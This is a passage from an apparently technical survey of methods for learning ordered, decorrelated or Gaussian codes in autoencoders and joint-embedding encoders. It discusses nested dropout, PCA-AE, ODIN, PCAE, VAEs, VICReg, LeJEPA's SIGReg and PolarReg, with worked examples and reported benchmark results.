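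2(d − 1)(λ₁ − λ_d)·Σ(λᵢ − λ_d) / (λ₁λ_d)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to d − 1. For a weighted version of the loss over partial codes, the bound is

8λ₁(d − 1)² / (λ₁ − λ_d)

If the eigenvalues are 20, 19, …, 1, the two bounds are about 6,200 and 3,000. For 100 eigenvalues running from 100 down to 1, they are about 950,000 and 79,000. Both bounds assume the best possible weights, and choosing those would require knowing the eigenvalues beforehand.

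Close eigenvalues also slow training. Oftadeh and colleagues' network found most directions quickly but needed many more iterations for the last few, where neighbouring eigenvalues were nearly equal. Misaligned axes barely affect the training or validation loss, so if training stops when the loss levels off, the network may have found the correct subspace while its axes are still at an arbitrary angle.

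Bao and colleagues' remedy, the rotation augmented gradient, adds a small rotation to the encoder and the opposite rotation to the decoder at each step, on top of the usual update. The two rotations cancel in the product DE, so they do not change the reconstruction. The rotation between two coordinates is proportional to their covariance, so it stops when they are uncorrelated. In the running example, θ changes at a rate of −(3/4)·sin 2θ times the learning rate, which brings it to zero from any angle within 90 degrees. At exactly 90 degrees, where the components are in the wrong order, the rotation also stops, but any small disturbance restarts it.

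This method adds no term to the loss, and Bao and colleagues note that its update is not the gradient of any loss function. The update resembles a learning rule from 1989, which Sanger proved converges to the eigenvectors.

On MNIST with 20 coordinates, the new method aligned the axes faster than unequal decay did under the same optimiser. Bao and colleagues also tested data with 1,000 dimensions, where neither unequal decay nor the loss over partial codes came reasonably close to the principal axes within 50,000 passes when the code was large. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, sped both up but did not solve the problem, and Adam does not work directly with the new method. A simple alternative for a linear network is to run ordinary PCA on its reconstructions after training.

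When the principal axes mix the causes behind the data, the summed loss is lower for the mixture than for the separate causes. In the earlier example, two equally strong causes act along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best reconstruction from the first code coordinate alone has an error of L₁ = 1 if that coordinate equals either cause, and 0.4 if it equals their sum. A network whose first coordinate already followed one cause would therefore lower its loss by mixing in the other.

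## Orthogonal and ordered axes in nonlinear encoders

In a linear autoencoder, rescaling the decoder's columns to length 1 makes the variances of the code coordinates comparable. A nonlinear decoder has no such columns. It can stretch a coordinate by any factor, and by different factors in different places, so a coordinate with a small variance may still control most of the output.

### When variance stops measuring importance

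A simple example is data spread evenly over a rolled-up sheet of paper. The sheet is two units wide and one unit high, and it is rolled so that the width curls and the height stays straight. A nonlinear encoder can unroll the sheet, which PCA cannot do, and the natural code for a data point is its position (x, y) on the flat sheet. The variances of x and y are 1/3 and 1/12, so the width accounts for 80% of the total variance and the height for 20%.

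Now suppose the encoder outputs (x/4, y) and the decoder begins by multiplying the first coordinate by 4. Every reconstruction stays the same, but the variances are now 1/48 and 1/12, so the two percentages have swapped.

This is a problem for methods that order a code by its variances. *Discovering Nonlinear Static Relationships in Unlabeled Dataset using Autoencoder with Ordered Variance* (2024) introduces one such method, AEO. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus the variances of the code coordinates, each multiplied by its own coefficient, and a penalty on the network's weights. If the encoder divides the whole code by 100 and the decoder multiplies it back, the variance term falls by a factor of 10,000 but the order of the coordinates doesn't change. The weight penalty discourages this rescaling, because undoing the shrinkage takes larger decoder weights. But the variances then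 depend partly on the weight penalty and not only on the data.

A follow-up, *State-Space Neural Network with Ordered Variance for Model Order Determination* (2024), uses the same idea to choose how many variables a model of a changing system needs. It shows that a network with ordered variances exists, but this guarantee is weak by itself because rescaling the coordinates can put the variances of any code in order.

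POLCA-Net, another method from 2024, penalises covariance between coordinates and adds a "center of mass" term that concentrates information in the early coordinates. Schreiber and colleagues argue that the variance measured in the code has "no intrinsic meaning" in either AEO or POLCA-Net, because the decoder can undo any change of scale.

### Ordering by reconstruction

The reconstruction error has the units of the data, so rescaling the code cannot change it. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, used it to order the code of a deep network. For each training example they draw a random cut-off b, keep the first b code coordinates, set the rest to zero and update the network on the resulting error. On average, this minimises

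p(1)L₁ + p(2)L₂ + … + p(d)L_d

where L_b is the reconstruction error from the first b coordinates and p(b) is the probability of that cut-off. The summed loss of Oftadeh and colleagues is the case in which all the weights are equal. Every cut-off needs a positive probability. If training never cuts between two neighbouring coordinates, nothing determines which of them comes first.

Rippel and colleagues chose p(b) = ρ^(b−1)(1 − ρ), which falls by a constant factor from each cut-off to the next. With ρ = 0.9, a cut-off beyond the 50th coordinate comes up about once in 200 draws, so the later coordinates barely train. They addressed this with unit sweeping, which freezes each coordinate once it has converged and moves on to the next. In *Variational Nested Dropout*, Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021) let the network learn the cut-off probabilities rather than fixing them in advance.

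Rippel and colleagues wanted nested dropout mainly for fast search and adjustable compression, rather than for making the code readable. They trained on 79 million small colour images. In a binary code with ordered bits, the first bit splits the collection in two, the second splits each part again, and a search can stop as soon as few enough candidates remain. With codes of 2,048 bits, searching a million entries took 200 microseconds on average, 15,000 times faster than comparing the query with every entry. *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (2020), which extends the method to invertible networks, mentions the same two uses. Both require the early coordinates to carry a lot of information, but neither requires people to know what each coordinate represents.

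Ladjal, Newson and Pham did want to name them, and they built the order into the training schedule. In *PCAAE*, later published as *PCA-AE*, they first train an autoencoder with a single code coordinate. They then freeze its encoder, throw away the decoder, and train a second one-coordinate encoder together with a new decoder that receives both coordinates. Each further stage adds one more coordinate in the same way. At stage k, the loss is

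reconstruction error + λ·Σ (E[zᵢz_k])²

where the sum runs over the frozen coordinates i < k. A normalisation step gives every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1, so the term in brackets is a covariance. The finished code is therefore approximately white, and its variances cannot rank the coordinates. Only the stage at which each one joined the code does that.

The researchers note that in staged training, an autoencoder may need more freedom than one new coordinate gives it, and they suggest adding coordinates in small groups. Schreiber and colleagues object to staged training because later stages often take over part of what the frozen coordinates had explained.

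Their own method, the Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Network (ODIN), trains everything at once. Its loss is

L₁ + L₂ + … + L_d + λ·Σ (S_ij)², with S = ZᵀZ

where Z has one row per example and one column per code coordinate, and the second sum runs over all pairs i < j. The first part orders the coordinates, and the second is the decorrelation penalty. A single decoder handles all the partial codes, with zeros in place of the missing coordinates. In informal comparisons it reconstructed about as well as a separate decoder for each partial code, with far fewer parameters.

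For linear networks, Schreiber and colleagues prove that the solution that minimizes this loss is the principal components in order. But the minimum value they give appears to be the variance captured by the partial codes rather than the remaining error. For eigenvalues 4 and 1, their formula gives 2 × 4 + 1 = 9, whereas the remaining error is L₁ + L₂ = 1 + 0 = 1. The two quantities always add up to a constant, here 10, so the solution is the same either way.

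### Ordered, independent and still unreadable

Ordering by reconstruction avoids the rescaling problem but has a different weakness. The outputs of a decoder with one input form a curve in the data space, and L₁ is at best the mean squared distance from the data to that curve. On the sheet of paper, the obvious curve runs left to right through the middle. The first coordinate is then x, and L₁ is the variance of y, which is 1/12.

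A curve that crosses the sheet five times, back and forth, comes within 0.1 of every point and reduces the error 25-fold, to 1/300. But the position along this curve is a mixture of x and y. As it increases, the point moves right, then left at a slightly greater height, then right again.

The second coordinate is the height above or below the nearest line of the path. Together the two coordinates reconstruct every point exactly. They are independent, and therefore uncorrelated, because the position along the path gives no information about the height. ODIN's loss is therefore lower for this code than for (x, y), although only (x, y) is easy to interpret.

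The lawnmower code jumps wherever a point lies halfway between two lines, and networks tend to learn smoother functions, so training may well not produce it. But the loss doesn't prevent this code, and a larger network can follow a more winding path. Zhan and colleagues make a related objection to staged training, that the best curve through the data may not exist or may not be unique. On the sheet, no best curve exists because more crossings always reduce the error.

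### Preserving distances

Zhan and colleagues keep variance as the measure of importance and take away the decoder's freedom to rescale. The loss of their principal component autoencoder (PCAE) is

L_recon + β·(Σ γᵢVar(zᵢ) + L_iso)

with increasing weights γ₁ < γ₂ < …, and

L_iso = average of |d(x, x′)² − ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖²| over pairs of examples

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between data points x and x′ along the surface the data lie on. For the rolled-up paper, it is the distance an ant would walk between them. PCAE estimates this distance from a graph of the data points.

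This term penalises (x/4, y), which changes distances, and the lawnmower code, in which neighbouring points on different lines can end up far apart. Only (x, y) and its shifted, rotated or mirrored versions preserve every distance with two coordinates. The variance penalty distinguishes between the rotations, as in a linear network, and is smallest when the first coordinate follows the width.

Shrinking the code also lowers the variance penalty, which would distort the distances. Zhan and colleagues prove that this does not happen as long as every γᵢ is below 2. The proof uses the fact that the variance of a coordinate is half the mean squared difference in that coordinate between two random examples. Shrinking the squared distances by δ on average therefore lowers the variance penalty by less than δ but raises L_iso by δ.

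PCAE in effect flattens the data and then applies PCA, so, like PCA, it has trouble with causes that are not perpendicular or that contribute equal variance.

Some surfaces cannot be mapped to a flat code without changing the distances along them. For example, suppose four points are equally spaced on a circle of circumference 4, so that neighbours are 1 apart along the circle and opposite points are 2 apart. In a flat code that preserved these distances, the second point would have to lie exactly halfway between the first and third, because it is 1 away from each and they are 2 apart. The fourth point would have to lie in the same place for the same reason, although it should be 2 away from the second. Pictures of an object that turns all the way round have this circular structure.

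Zhan and colleagues tested whether PCAE finds the right number of coordinates on two artificial image datasets. With shape held fixed, the dSprites images vary in four factors (scale, orientation and two for position) and the 3DShapes images in five (three hues, scale and orientation). The paper's text swaps these two totals, but its table lists them correctly. Each network had 16 code coordinates. For PCAE, they counted how many coordinates were needed to reach 99% of the code's variance. For the other methods, whose variances have no fixed scale, they used a separate relevance score.

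| Method | dSprites | 3DShapes |
|---|---|---|
| True number of factors | 4 | 5 |
| PCAE | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Weighted sum of partial-code losses | 7.40 | 6.20 |
| PCA-AE | 15.60 | 14.40 |
| PCAE without the distance term | 12.80 | 14.40 |
| PCAE without the variance term | 9.80 | 10.00 |

The last two rows show that PCAE needs both terms. Without the distance term, the variances of the coordinates no longer reflect the data. Without the variance term, the code can preserve the distances but be rotated by any angle, which spreads four or five factors over about ten coordinates. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PCA-AE, which fixes the number of coordinates in advance and was not designed to estimate it.

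The exact scores of 4.00 and 5.00 also depended on how the data were prepared. Zhan and colleagues cut the range of orientations in dSprites because a full circle might have added a dimension. In 3DShapes, scale and orientation together contributed far less than 1% of the variance, too little to distinguish from noise, so they halved the range of hues. A method that ranks factors by variance could therefore treat an object's rotation as noise, even though a viewer would notice it at once.

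The estimates also depend on the form of the distance term. Replacing it with the squared difference between the distances raised them to 5.20 and 6.40, and a logarithmic version gave 8.00 and 3.80. On photographs of celebrities, where the true number is unknown, PCAE's estimate is 16 coordinates at a threshold of 99% and 27 at 99.9%. Even a correct count does not establish that each coordinate follows one factor. If horizontal and vertical position contribute about equally to the variance, for example, PCAE can represent them by two diagonal axes and still give an estimate of four.

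PCAE's clearest practical advantage is speed. On the celebrity photographs, it takes about 9 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data), whether the code has 8 coordinates or 64. With 64 coordinates, PCA-AE takes 465 seconds, and the sum of partial-code losses takes 204 seconds because the decoder has to run on every partial code. PCAE also has to compute the distances between data points once, before training. Nested dropout avoids the repeated decoding by drawing only one cut-off per example, but it neglects the later coordinates.

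A PCA-guided autoencoder for thermography, the analysis of heat images, fixes both the scale and the axes of its code by training the code to match the data's PCA scores. However, as the match improves, the encoder approaches PCA's linear map, leaving only the decoder to handle nonlinear structure in the data.

### What counted as interpretable

Zhan and colleagues treat smoothness as part of interpretability. To measure it, they move from one image's code to another's in equal steps along a straight line, decode each step, and calculate how much the size of the change between successive images varies. Less variation means a smoother transition. On MNIST, the variation is 4.55% for PCAE, 5.78% for the closest competitor, and 33.44% for the sum of partial-code losses.

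This score does not measure whether an axis is readable. If we rotate the code and have the decoder undo the rotation first, straight lines remain straight, equal steps remain equal, and the decoded images are identical, so the score does not change. The distances that PCAE preserves do not change either. Smoothness is useful for blending two images, but it gives no reason to read the code along one set of axes instead of another.

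Schreiber and colleagues rely more on stability across training runs, which does depend on the axes. They first trained linear networks seven times each on 10,000 points from a stretched three-dimensional Gaussian cloud. The ordinary autoencoder's first direction matched the first principal component reasonably well in two of the seven runs. ODIN recovered all three components in order every time. POLCA-Net came close on the first two but missed the third. These results confirm the linear theory, but Schreiber and colleagues describe a nonlinear version of the test only in words, reporting that ODIN separated and sorted the variables.

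Their main nonlinear test used the digits 1 and 2 from MNIST and codes with seven coordinates. The reconstruction error fell steadily as they added coordinates, from 0.036 with one to 0.027 with two and 0.015 with five, along nearly the same curve in all ten runs. They also report that the coordinates' "modes" agreed between runs with a correlation above 0.999. (They claim this for modes 1 to 10, although the code has only seven coordinates.)

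A mode is the sum of all the training images, each weighted by its value on one coordinate. It therefore captures only the linear relation between the coordinate and the pixels, and two different coordinates can have the same mode. For example, suppose the data is a single number x with a standard normal distribution. The codes z = x and z = x + x² − 1 both have a covariance of 1 with x, so they have the same mode. But the second code equals −1 at both x = 0 and x = −1, so it does not distinguish these two inputs. Agreement above 0.999 is good evidence that ODIN's runs found similar codes, but it does not show that the codes are the same.

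Stability doesn't make a coordinate interpretable either, since a network could find the same mixture of causes every time. Schreiber and colleagues therefore examined what the coordinates represent. The first separates the two digits. Given a random 1 and a random 2, it ranks them correctly 99.4% of the time, compared with 97.9% for ordinary PCA and 96.4% for the ordinary autoencoder, so most of this separation does not require ODIN.

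Among the 1s, the second coordinate follows the slant of the stroke. Among the 2s, the third coordinate separates curly bottoms from flat ones. These descriptions are easy to understand, but each is based on only one of the two digits and may not fit the other. Schreiber and colleagues list description by domain experts among their criteria, but they wrote these descriptions themselves. Neither they nor Zhan and colleagues report asking an outsider to interpret the axes.

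*PCAAE* measures how coordinates correlate with known attributes, which relies less on the researchers' impressions. On images of ellipses that varied in both axis lengths and in rotation, the first coordinate correlated with the area at 0.97. The other two correlated with two ratios between the ellipse's diameters, at 0.61 and 0.72. An ordinary autoencoder spread the area over two coordinates (0.51 and 0.64), though several variational autoencoders also concentrated it in one. The researchers concede that an ellipse has many valid descriptions and that other methods could not be expected to find these two ratios.

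Applying the method directly to photographs of faces gave very blurry results, so the researchers instead applied it to the 512 input numbers of an existing image generator, in a small region around one portrait, and used separate classifiers to judge the output. The first three of five coordinates correlated with hair colour (0.70), head pose (0.80) and gender (0.56). The last two did not correlate above 0.24 with any of these attributes. The researchers warn that axes learned around one portrait may not be valid elsewhere in the generator's input space.

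The most demanding test of whether a coordinate can be named comes from applying ODIN to diamond sensors. Certain defects in diamond glow under laser light, and the spectrum of the glow changes with temperature. Schreiber and colleagues trained networks with five code coordinates on 144,000 such spectra, recorded while the sample warmed from 243 to 343 kelvin. They did not give the networks the temperatures. In all ten runs, ODIN's first coordinate followed the overall brightness of the spectrum and its second followed the temperature. A linear model needed only ODIN's first two coordinates to explain more than 80% of the variation in temperature, compared with an average of 3.2 coordinates from the ordinary autoencoder. With all five coordinates, both codes predicted the temperature about equally well, so ODIN captured about as much information about temperature as the ordinary autoencoder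 but put it in a predictable place.

The researchers then tested whether the first coordinate represents brightness, using new data in which they varied the laser's power and held the temperature fixed. As predicted, the encoder trained on the warming sample responded mainly in that coordinate and weakly in the others. There is less evidence that the second coordinate represents temperature. The sample warmed continuously during the recording, so anything else that drifted would also correlate with temperature, and the laser test cannot rule out that the coordinate tracks something else. The temperature coordinate's rank also depends on how the data are prepared. When Schreiber and colleagues subtracted each spectrum's mean before training, it moved from second to first.

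## Gaussian scores and how they are enforced

An encoder's coordinates can be ordered and uncorrelated but still depend on each other, like the two scores on the ellipse. Many researchers therefore also require the code to be jointly Gaussian, which makes uncorrelated coordinates independent. An analyst can then change one coordinate, keep the others fixed, and still have a code that an input could produce. The analyst can also easily generate new examples by decoding random draws from the Gaussian.

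Neither benefit requires equal variances. Gaussian scores with variances 4 and 1, as in the running example, are independent, easy to sample and still ranked by variance. But most methods aim for the isotropic Gaussian N(0, I), in which every coordinate has variance 1, because their designers do not want to favour any direction before they know how the code will be used.

Choosing an isotropic Gaussian makes the axes harder to interpret. Like any whitened code, it has no ranking by variance, and it also lacks the heavy tails that varimax needs. Something other than the distribution therefore has to determine the axes.

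### A penalty on each input's code

The encoder of a variational autoencoder maps each input to a Gaussian distribution, with a mean m and a variance s² for every code coordinate. The network then samples z = m + sε, where ε is standard normal noise, and the decoder reconstructs the input from z.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the data under the model, but computing that probability means integrating over every possible code. The standard solution, which Gögl and Yau (2026), in *Var-JEPA*, extend to pairs of inputs, is to maximise a lower bound on its logarithm:

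log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the cloud q(z|x) is from the standard normal. For a single coordinate it equals

½(m² + s² − ln s² − 1)

which is zero only if m = 0 and s = 1.

This term penalises the cloud of each input separately, which is much stricter than asking for the pooled codes of all inputs to be Gaussian. Suppose that every cloud has variance 0.01 and that the means follow a normal distribution with variance 0.99. The pooled codes then follow N(0, 1) exactly, and a penalty on the pooled distribution would be zero. But the average penalty per input is

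½(0.99 + 0.01 − ln 0.01 − 1) ≈ 2.30

In general, the average penalty is the divergence of the pooled distribution from N(0, I) plus the mutual information between input and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the input. In this example the first term is zero, so the whole penalty of 2.30 is mutual information.

The penalty is zero if every input is encoded as the same standard normal distribution. The code then contains no information about the input, and the decoder ignores it. This failure is called posterior collapse, and it can affect only some coordinates.

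A linear decoder shows when it happens. Let the decoder's assumed noise variance be σ², and let one code coordinate represent a principal component with eigenvalue λ. If λ is larger than σ², the best cloud has variance σ²/λ. Otherwise, the coordinate costs more in information than it saves in reconstruction error, and it collapses. With eigenvalues 4 and 1 and σ² = 0.5, the clouds have variances 0.125 and 0.5. With σ² = 2, the first cloud has variance 0.5 and the second coordinate collapses. (The pooled variance is 1 in every case, but the widths of the clouds still distinguish the two components, which matters for the axes that these networks learn.)

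In this linear case, collapse only discards weak components, much as weight decay does. It is more harmful when the decoder is powerful enough to model the data without the code. For instance, a text decoder that predicts each word from the previous ones may model the text well without using a code that could have described its topic.

### Encoders without a decoder

Many image encoders are trained without a decoder. Training instead pulls together the codes of two or more views of the same image, such as different crops. Encoders that predict one view's code from another's are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. Without a further constraint, an encoder can align all views perfectly by giving every image the same code. Gögl and Yau address this by adding decoders, because a constant code cannot reconstruct different images. But a reconstruction term does not keep every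 coordinate in use, as the linear example shows.

VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun introduced in 2021, uses no decoder and constrains the covariance matrix of the pooled codes. One term penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation falls below a target, which rules out constant codes. Another penalises covariances between coordinates.

These terms constrain only variances and covariances, so they do not rule out other kinds of dependence. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) gives an example in which two uncorrelated, standard normal coordinates form an X when plotted against each other.

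The earlier coin-toss example has this shape if both variances are 1, so that s₂ equals either s₁ or −s₁. Projecting the points onto the diagonal gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2, which is √2·s₁ half the time and exactly zero otherwise. The variance along the diagonal is 1, as it is in every other direction, but the projection isn't Gaussian because half of its values are exactly zero.

### Testing random projections

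LeJEPA, the method Balestriero and LeCun propose, uses projections like this to constrain the whole distribution. The justification is the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections are identical. A code therefore follows N(0, I) if its projection onto every direction of length 1 is standard normal. Their loss, sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), tests a random selection of directions:

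1. Draw a set of random directions of length 1. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024.
2. Project the batch of codes onto each direction, which gives one number per code.
3. For 17 values of t between −5 and 5, average e^(itx) over the projected numbers x. As a function of t, this average is the empirical characteristic function, which for a symmetric distribution is just the average of cos(tx).
4. Subtract e^(−t²/2), the characteristic function of the standard normal, and square the size of the difference. Multiply by a weight that favours small t, add up over t, and multiply by the batch size. The result is the Epps–Pulley statistic, a test of normality from 1983.
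5. Average the statistic over the directions.

When the points of the X are projected onto its diagonal, half land at 0 and contribute cos 0 = 1, and the cosines of the other half average e^(−t²), so the characteristic function is ½ + ½e^(−t²). At t = 2 this is 0.51, compared with 0.14 for a standard normal. Along the original axes, the characteristic function matches the standard normal's at every t.

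Balestriero and LeCun considered matching moments (averages of powers of x) instead. If the test in each direction checks only the mean and standard deviation, their method becomes VICReg in the limit of many directions. They prove that no finite number of moments determines a distribution, and higher moments make training unstable. For a moment of order k, the variance of the gradient estimate grows with k² times the moment of order 2(k − 1). For a standard normal, this product is 240 when k = 4 and about 8.6 million when k = 8. The characteristic function avoids this problem because e^(itx) always has size 1, which also keeps the gradients bounded.

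The full LeJEPA loss is

(1 − λ) × alignment + λ × SIGReg

where the alignment term is the average squared distance between the code of each view and the mean code of the image's larger crops. The default λ is 0.05.

The Cramér–Wold guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many directions, as *LeWorldModel* (2026) notes in applying SIGReg to world models. Balestriero and LeCun compensate by drawing new directions at every training step. In one test, they adjusted 512-dimensional points directly, without a network. Two of the dimensions formed an X, and the rest were already Gaussian. SIGReg still unfolded the X with only 16 new directions per step.

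LeJEPA trains image encoders well without the usual safeguards against collapse, such as a second, slowly updated copy of the network. A linear probe on the frozen network reaches 79% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The training loss is also a good guide to quality: its rank correlation with accuracy on later tasks is about 0.85.

The evidence that the codes are meaningful to people is a set of pictures for which Balestriero and LeCun ran PCA on the network's features for the patches of a photograph and coloured each patch by its first three components. The colours separate a parrot or a dog from the background. But the axes in these pictures come from the PCA, which was run after training. SIGReg constrains the distribution of whole-view codes over many photographs and does not determine any axes.

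Two later papers change the target or the test. *VISReg* (2026), which Balestriero co-wrote, points out that SIGReg's training signal weakens when the codes bunch together, and that its gradient is zero when every code is zero. *VISReg* therefore keeps VICReg's variance term to control the scale and uses random projections only for the shape. *UR-JEPA* (2026) argues that N(0, I) requires the codes to fill every dimension, even if the data vary in only a few ways. For example, an encoder with 64 coordinates could spread a two-dimensional sheet of data over all of them only by crumpling it, much as the lawnmower code folded a line across a sheet. *UR-JEPA* replaces the Gaussian with a target whose number of dimensions the designer chooses.

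### Where the argument needs a Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun defend the isotropic Gaussian as useful for tasks that are not known in advance. They consider freezing the encoder and training a simple model, called a probe, to predict labels from the codes. They conclude that the isotropic Gaussian minimises the probe's worst-case error over all the tasks one might choose.

For linear probes, the comparison is between codes with the same total variance. A probe with a penalty c on large weights underestimates the correct weight along a direction with variance v by a fraction c/(v + c). If the variances are 4 and 1 and c = 1, the probe underestimates the weight by 20% along the first axis and 50% along the second. An isotropic code with the same total has variance 2.5 in every direction, so the probe underestimates every weight by 29%. The isotropic code is therefore better for a task that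 depends only on the second axis, which is the worst case for the unequal code, but worse for a task that depends only on the first.

Their second argument is about a probe fitted without a penalty. The variance of its weights is proportional to the sum of 1/v over the axes, which is 1.25 for the unequal code and 0.8 for the isotropic one. But the unequal code's noisier weights do not make its predictions noisier, because the error in each weight affects predictions in proportion to the variance of its coordinate. The total is 4 × ¼ + 1 × 1 = 2 for the unequal code and 2 × (2.5 × 0.4) = 2 for the isotropic one.

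Both arguments for linear probes depend only on the covariance matrix, so they support VICReg's target as well as SIGReg's. By these arguments, codes distributed in the shape of an X would do as well as Gaussian codes with the same covariance.

The reason to use a Gaussian comes from nonlinear probes, such as one that averages the labels of all training codes within a small radius. If the codes are denser on one side of a point, that side contributes more labels to the average and biases the prediction. Balestriero and LeCun show that the squared bias grows with J, the average squared slope of the logarithm of the density. For given variances, J is smallest for a Gaussian, where it equals the sum of the reciprocals of the variances. Among Gaussians with the same total variance, J is smallest when the variances are equal.

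This proof assumes that the density is smooth and the radius small. It also assumes that the labels change equally fast, on average, in every direction of the code. This assumption is reasonable if nothing is known about the tasks, but it builds in the conclusion that no direction should be special. A person who hopes to read a code axis by axis needs the opposite, a code in which some directions matter more than others.

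### Collapsed codes that pass the test

In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) also object to the worst-case argument because real tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances. Their main criticisms are that SIGReg enforces its target weakly and that the target is wrong for this kind of training.

To test the first claim, they built batches of 256 codes with 64 coordinates, each batch confined to a randomly oriented subspace of fewer dimensions. They then adjusted the codes within the subspace to minimize SIGReg, and compared the result with SIGReg's values on 1,000 batches of genuine Gaussian samples. At the usual 5% threshold, every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed the test and scored better than all the genuine ones. Of the batches confined to 32 dimensions, 90% passed. With 256 coordinates, batches passed with three quarters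 of the dimensions missing.

A random direction mixes all the dimensions, so variance along it hardly shows whether some are unused. If Gaussian codes occupy 48 of 64 dimensions and keep the same total variance, their variance along a random direction is typically within about 0.10 of 1. The measured variance of 256 samples from a Gaussian that fills all 64 dimensions is typically off by about 0.09 through chance alone, so the two cases look alike. Testing more directions does not help, because every direction has the same problem, but using a larger batch does. With 1,024 codes, the chance error falls to about 0.04, and the test correctly rejects batches confined to 48 dimensions.

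Das and Chaudhari designed these batches to pass the test, so the batches do not show what happens in ordinary training. To study ordinary training, they measured the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions defined as (Σv)²/Σv², where the v are the eigenvalues of the code's covariance matrix. For eigenvalues 4 and 1, the ratio is 25/17, or about 1.5 out of 2. They trained an encoder with 64 coordinates on Tiny-ImageNet-200, a set of small photographs, and measured the codes of 10,000 other images. The ratio was 22.6 after 40 epochs and about 40 after 200, compared with close to 64 for an isotropic code.

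This result complicates claims that the benefit comes from isotropy itself. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) reports that SIGReg improved reinforcement learning agents more than several other regularisers did, including a penalty on the length of the code. The paper attributes the gains to matching an isotropic Gaussian, but the gains alone do not show that the codes became isotropic or that isotropy caused the improvement.

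### Length and direction

The second criticism concerns a conflict within LeJEPA's loss. If u follows N(0, I), its length is independent of its direction. Das and Chaudhari argue that the alignment term works against this. Suppose that all views of image i have codes of the same length ρᵢ, and let Dᵢ measure how much their directions disagree. The alignment term is then proportional to

Σ ρᵢ²Dᵢ

Disagreements between long codes therefore add more to the alignment term. Suppose a clear image has D = 0.1, an ambiguous one has D = 0.4, and their codes have squared lengths of 50 and 80. If the ambiguous image has the longer code, the sum is 0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 37. Swapping the lengths reduces it to 28 without changing the overall distribution of lengths. Ambiguous images tend to lie in particular directions, such as those between two classes, so the alignment term makes length depend on direction.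 In the networks that Das and Chaudhari trained with SIGReg, the further an image's code points from the mean code of its class, the shorter the code is on average.

Regularisers normally conflict with the main objective, so a conflict between two loss terms is not a flaw in itself. Das and Chaudhari therefore tested whether independence between length and direction helps or hurts. They replaced SIGReg with separate penalties for three properties of an isotropic Gaussian: the distribution of lengths, the even spread of directions, and the independence of length and direction. They then dropped the third penalty. The table gives linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, averaged over three runs.

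| Regulariser | Accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Lengths, directions and independence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Lengths and directions only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

Enforcing the Gaussian more fully than SIGReg does raised accuracy by about one point, so SIGReg's weaker enforcement seems to reduce accuracy. No longer requiring the codes' lengths and directions to be independent raised it by another point. These results suggest that spreading out the codes helps but that a true isotropic Gaussian is not the best target here. Dropping the independence requirement does not let the code collapse. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and directions each have the right distribution, a 256-coordinate code has a mean square between 0.88 and 1.12 along every direction, however the two depend on each other.

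PolarReg, their final method, turns the two remaining penalties into a target position for each code and pulls the code toward it. It reaches 82.42% accuracy on ImageNet-100. On ImageNet-1k, they compared it with LeJEPA and VISReg using two sizes of vision transformer, a common type of image network. After 100 epochs, PolarReg reached 75.5% with the smaller network and 77.2% with the larger one, compared with 72.1% and 75.6% for LeJEPA. With the larger network, PolarReg took 86 epochs to match the accuracy VISReg reached after 400, and after 400 epochs it was 1.8 points ahead, at 78.8%.

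The size of PolarReg's advantage over LeJEPA is uncertain. Balestriero and LeCun report 77.1% for a LeJEPA network of the larger size, but they used a probe trained alongside the encoder, so the gap may partly reflect differences in how the two teams measured accuracy. PolarReg is also not the most accurate method. In Das and Chaudhari's own comparison, the older method iBOT reaches 79.8% with the smaller network.

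The two teams also disagree about how much tuning LeJEPA needs. Balestriero and LeCun describe its performance as stable across settings. Das and Chaudhari report differences of up to 7.7 points on ImageNet-100 between values of λ, which they attribute to the conflict between the two terms. They used a single setting of PolarReg in all their experiments.

PolarReg gives no more reason than SIGReg to interpret individual coordinates, because it depends only on the lengths of the codes and the angles between them, which stay the same if all the codes rotate together. But a code's length can be interpreted without choosing axes. Among photographs of black-footed ferrets, those with the longest codes tend to show animals that look less hidden and less ambiguous. On ImageNet-1k, a linear probe on PolarReg's codes classifies 76.7% of all images correctly, and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest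 codes.

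## Disentangled representations and why they sometimes line up with axes

A code can follow an isotropic Gaussian exactly even if none of its coordinates means anything to a person. Researchers who want meaningful coordinates usually aim for a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate changes with only one factor of variation. These factors are the variables that generated the data, such as an object's position, size or colour.

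Decorrelation and independence describe how the coordinates relate to one another, so an analyst can check them from the codes alone. Disentanglement describes how the coordinates relate to the factors, so checking it requires knowing the factors. Identifiability is a guarantee that a training method recovers the factors, up to a stated ambiguity. Without that guarantee, a network can still learn a disentangled code by luck.

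### Height and weight

Independence and disentanglement can be incompatible. Suppose that pictures of people vary in height h and weight w, that both are Gaussian with variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. The code (h, w) is disentangled, but its coordinates are correlated. PCA returns two independent coordinates that each mix height and weight: the sum h + w and the difference h − w, which one might call size and build.

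Another independent code is (h, w − 0.6h). Its first coordinate is height, and its second is how heavy a person is compared with others of the same height. The second coordinate is easy to understand and often useful, but it differs from weight itself.

No code with independent coordinates can have one coordinate that records only height and another that records only weight. Tall people tend to be heavier, so knowing the first coordinate would help us predict the second.

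### Scoring a code

Two fair coins, a and b, each with value 0 or 1, can be encoded as (a, b), (a, a + b) or (a + b, a − b). Each code determines both values, but the codes differ in how much they mix them.

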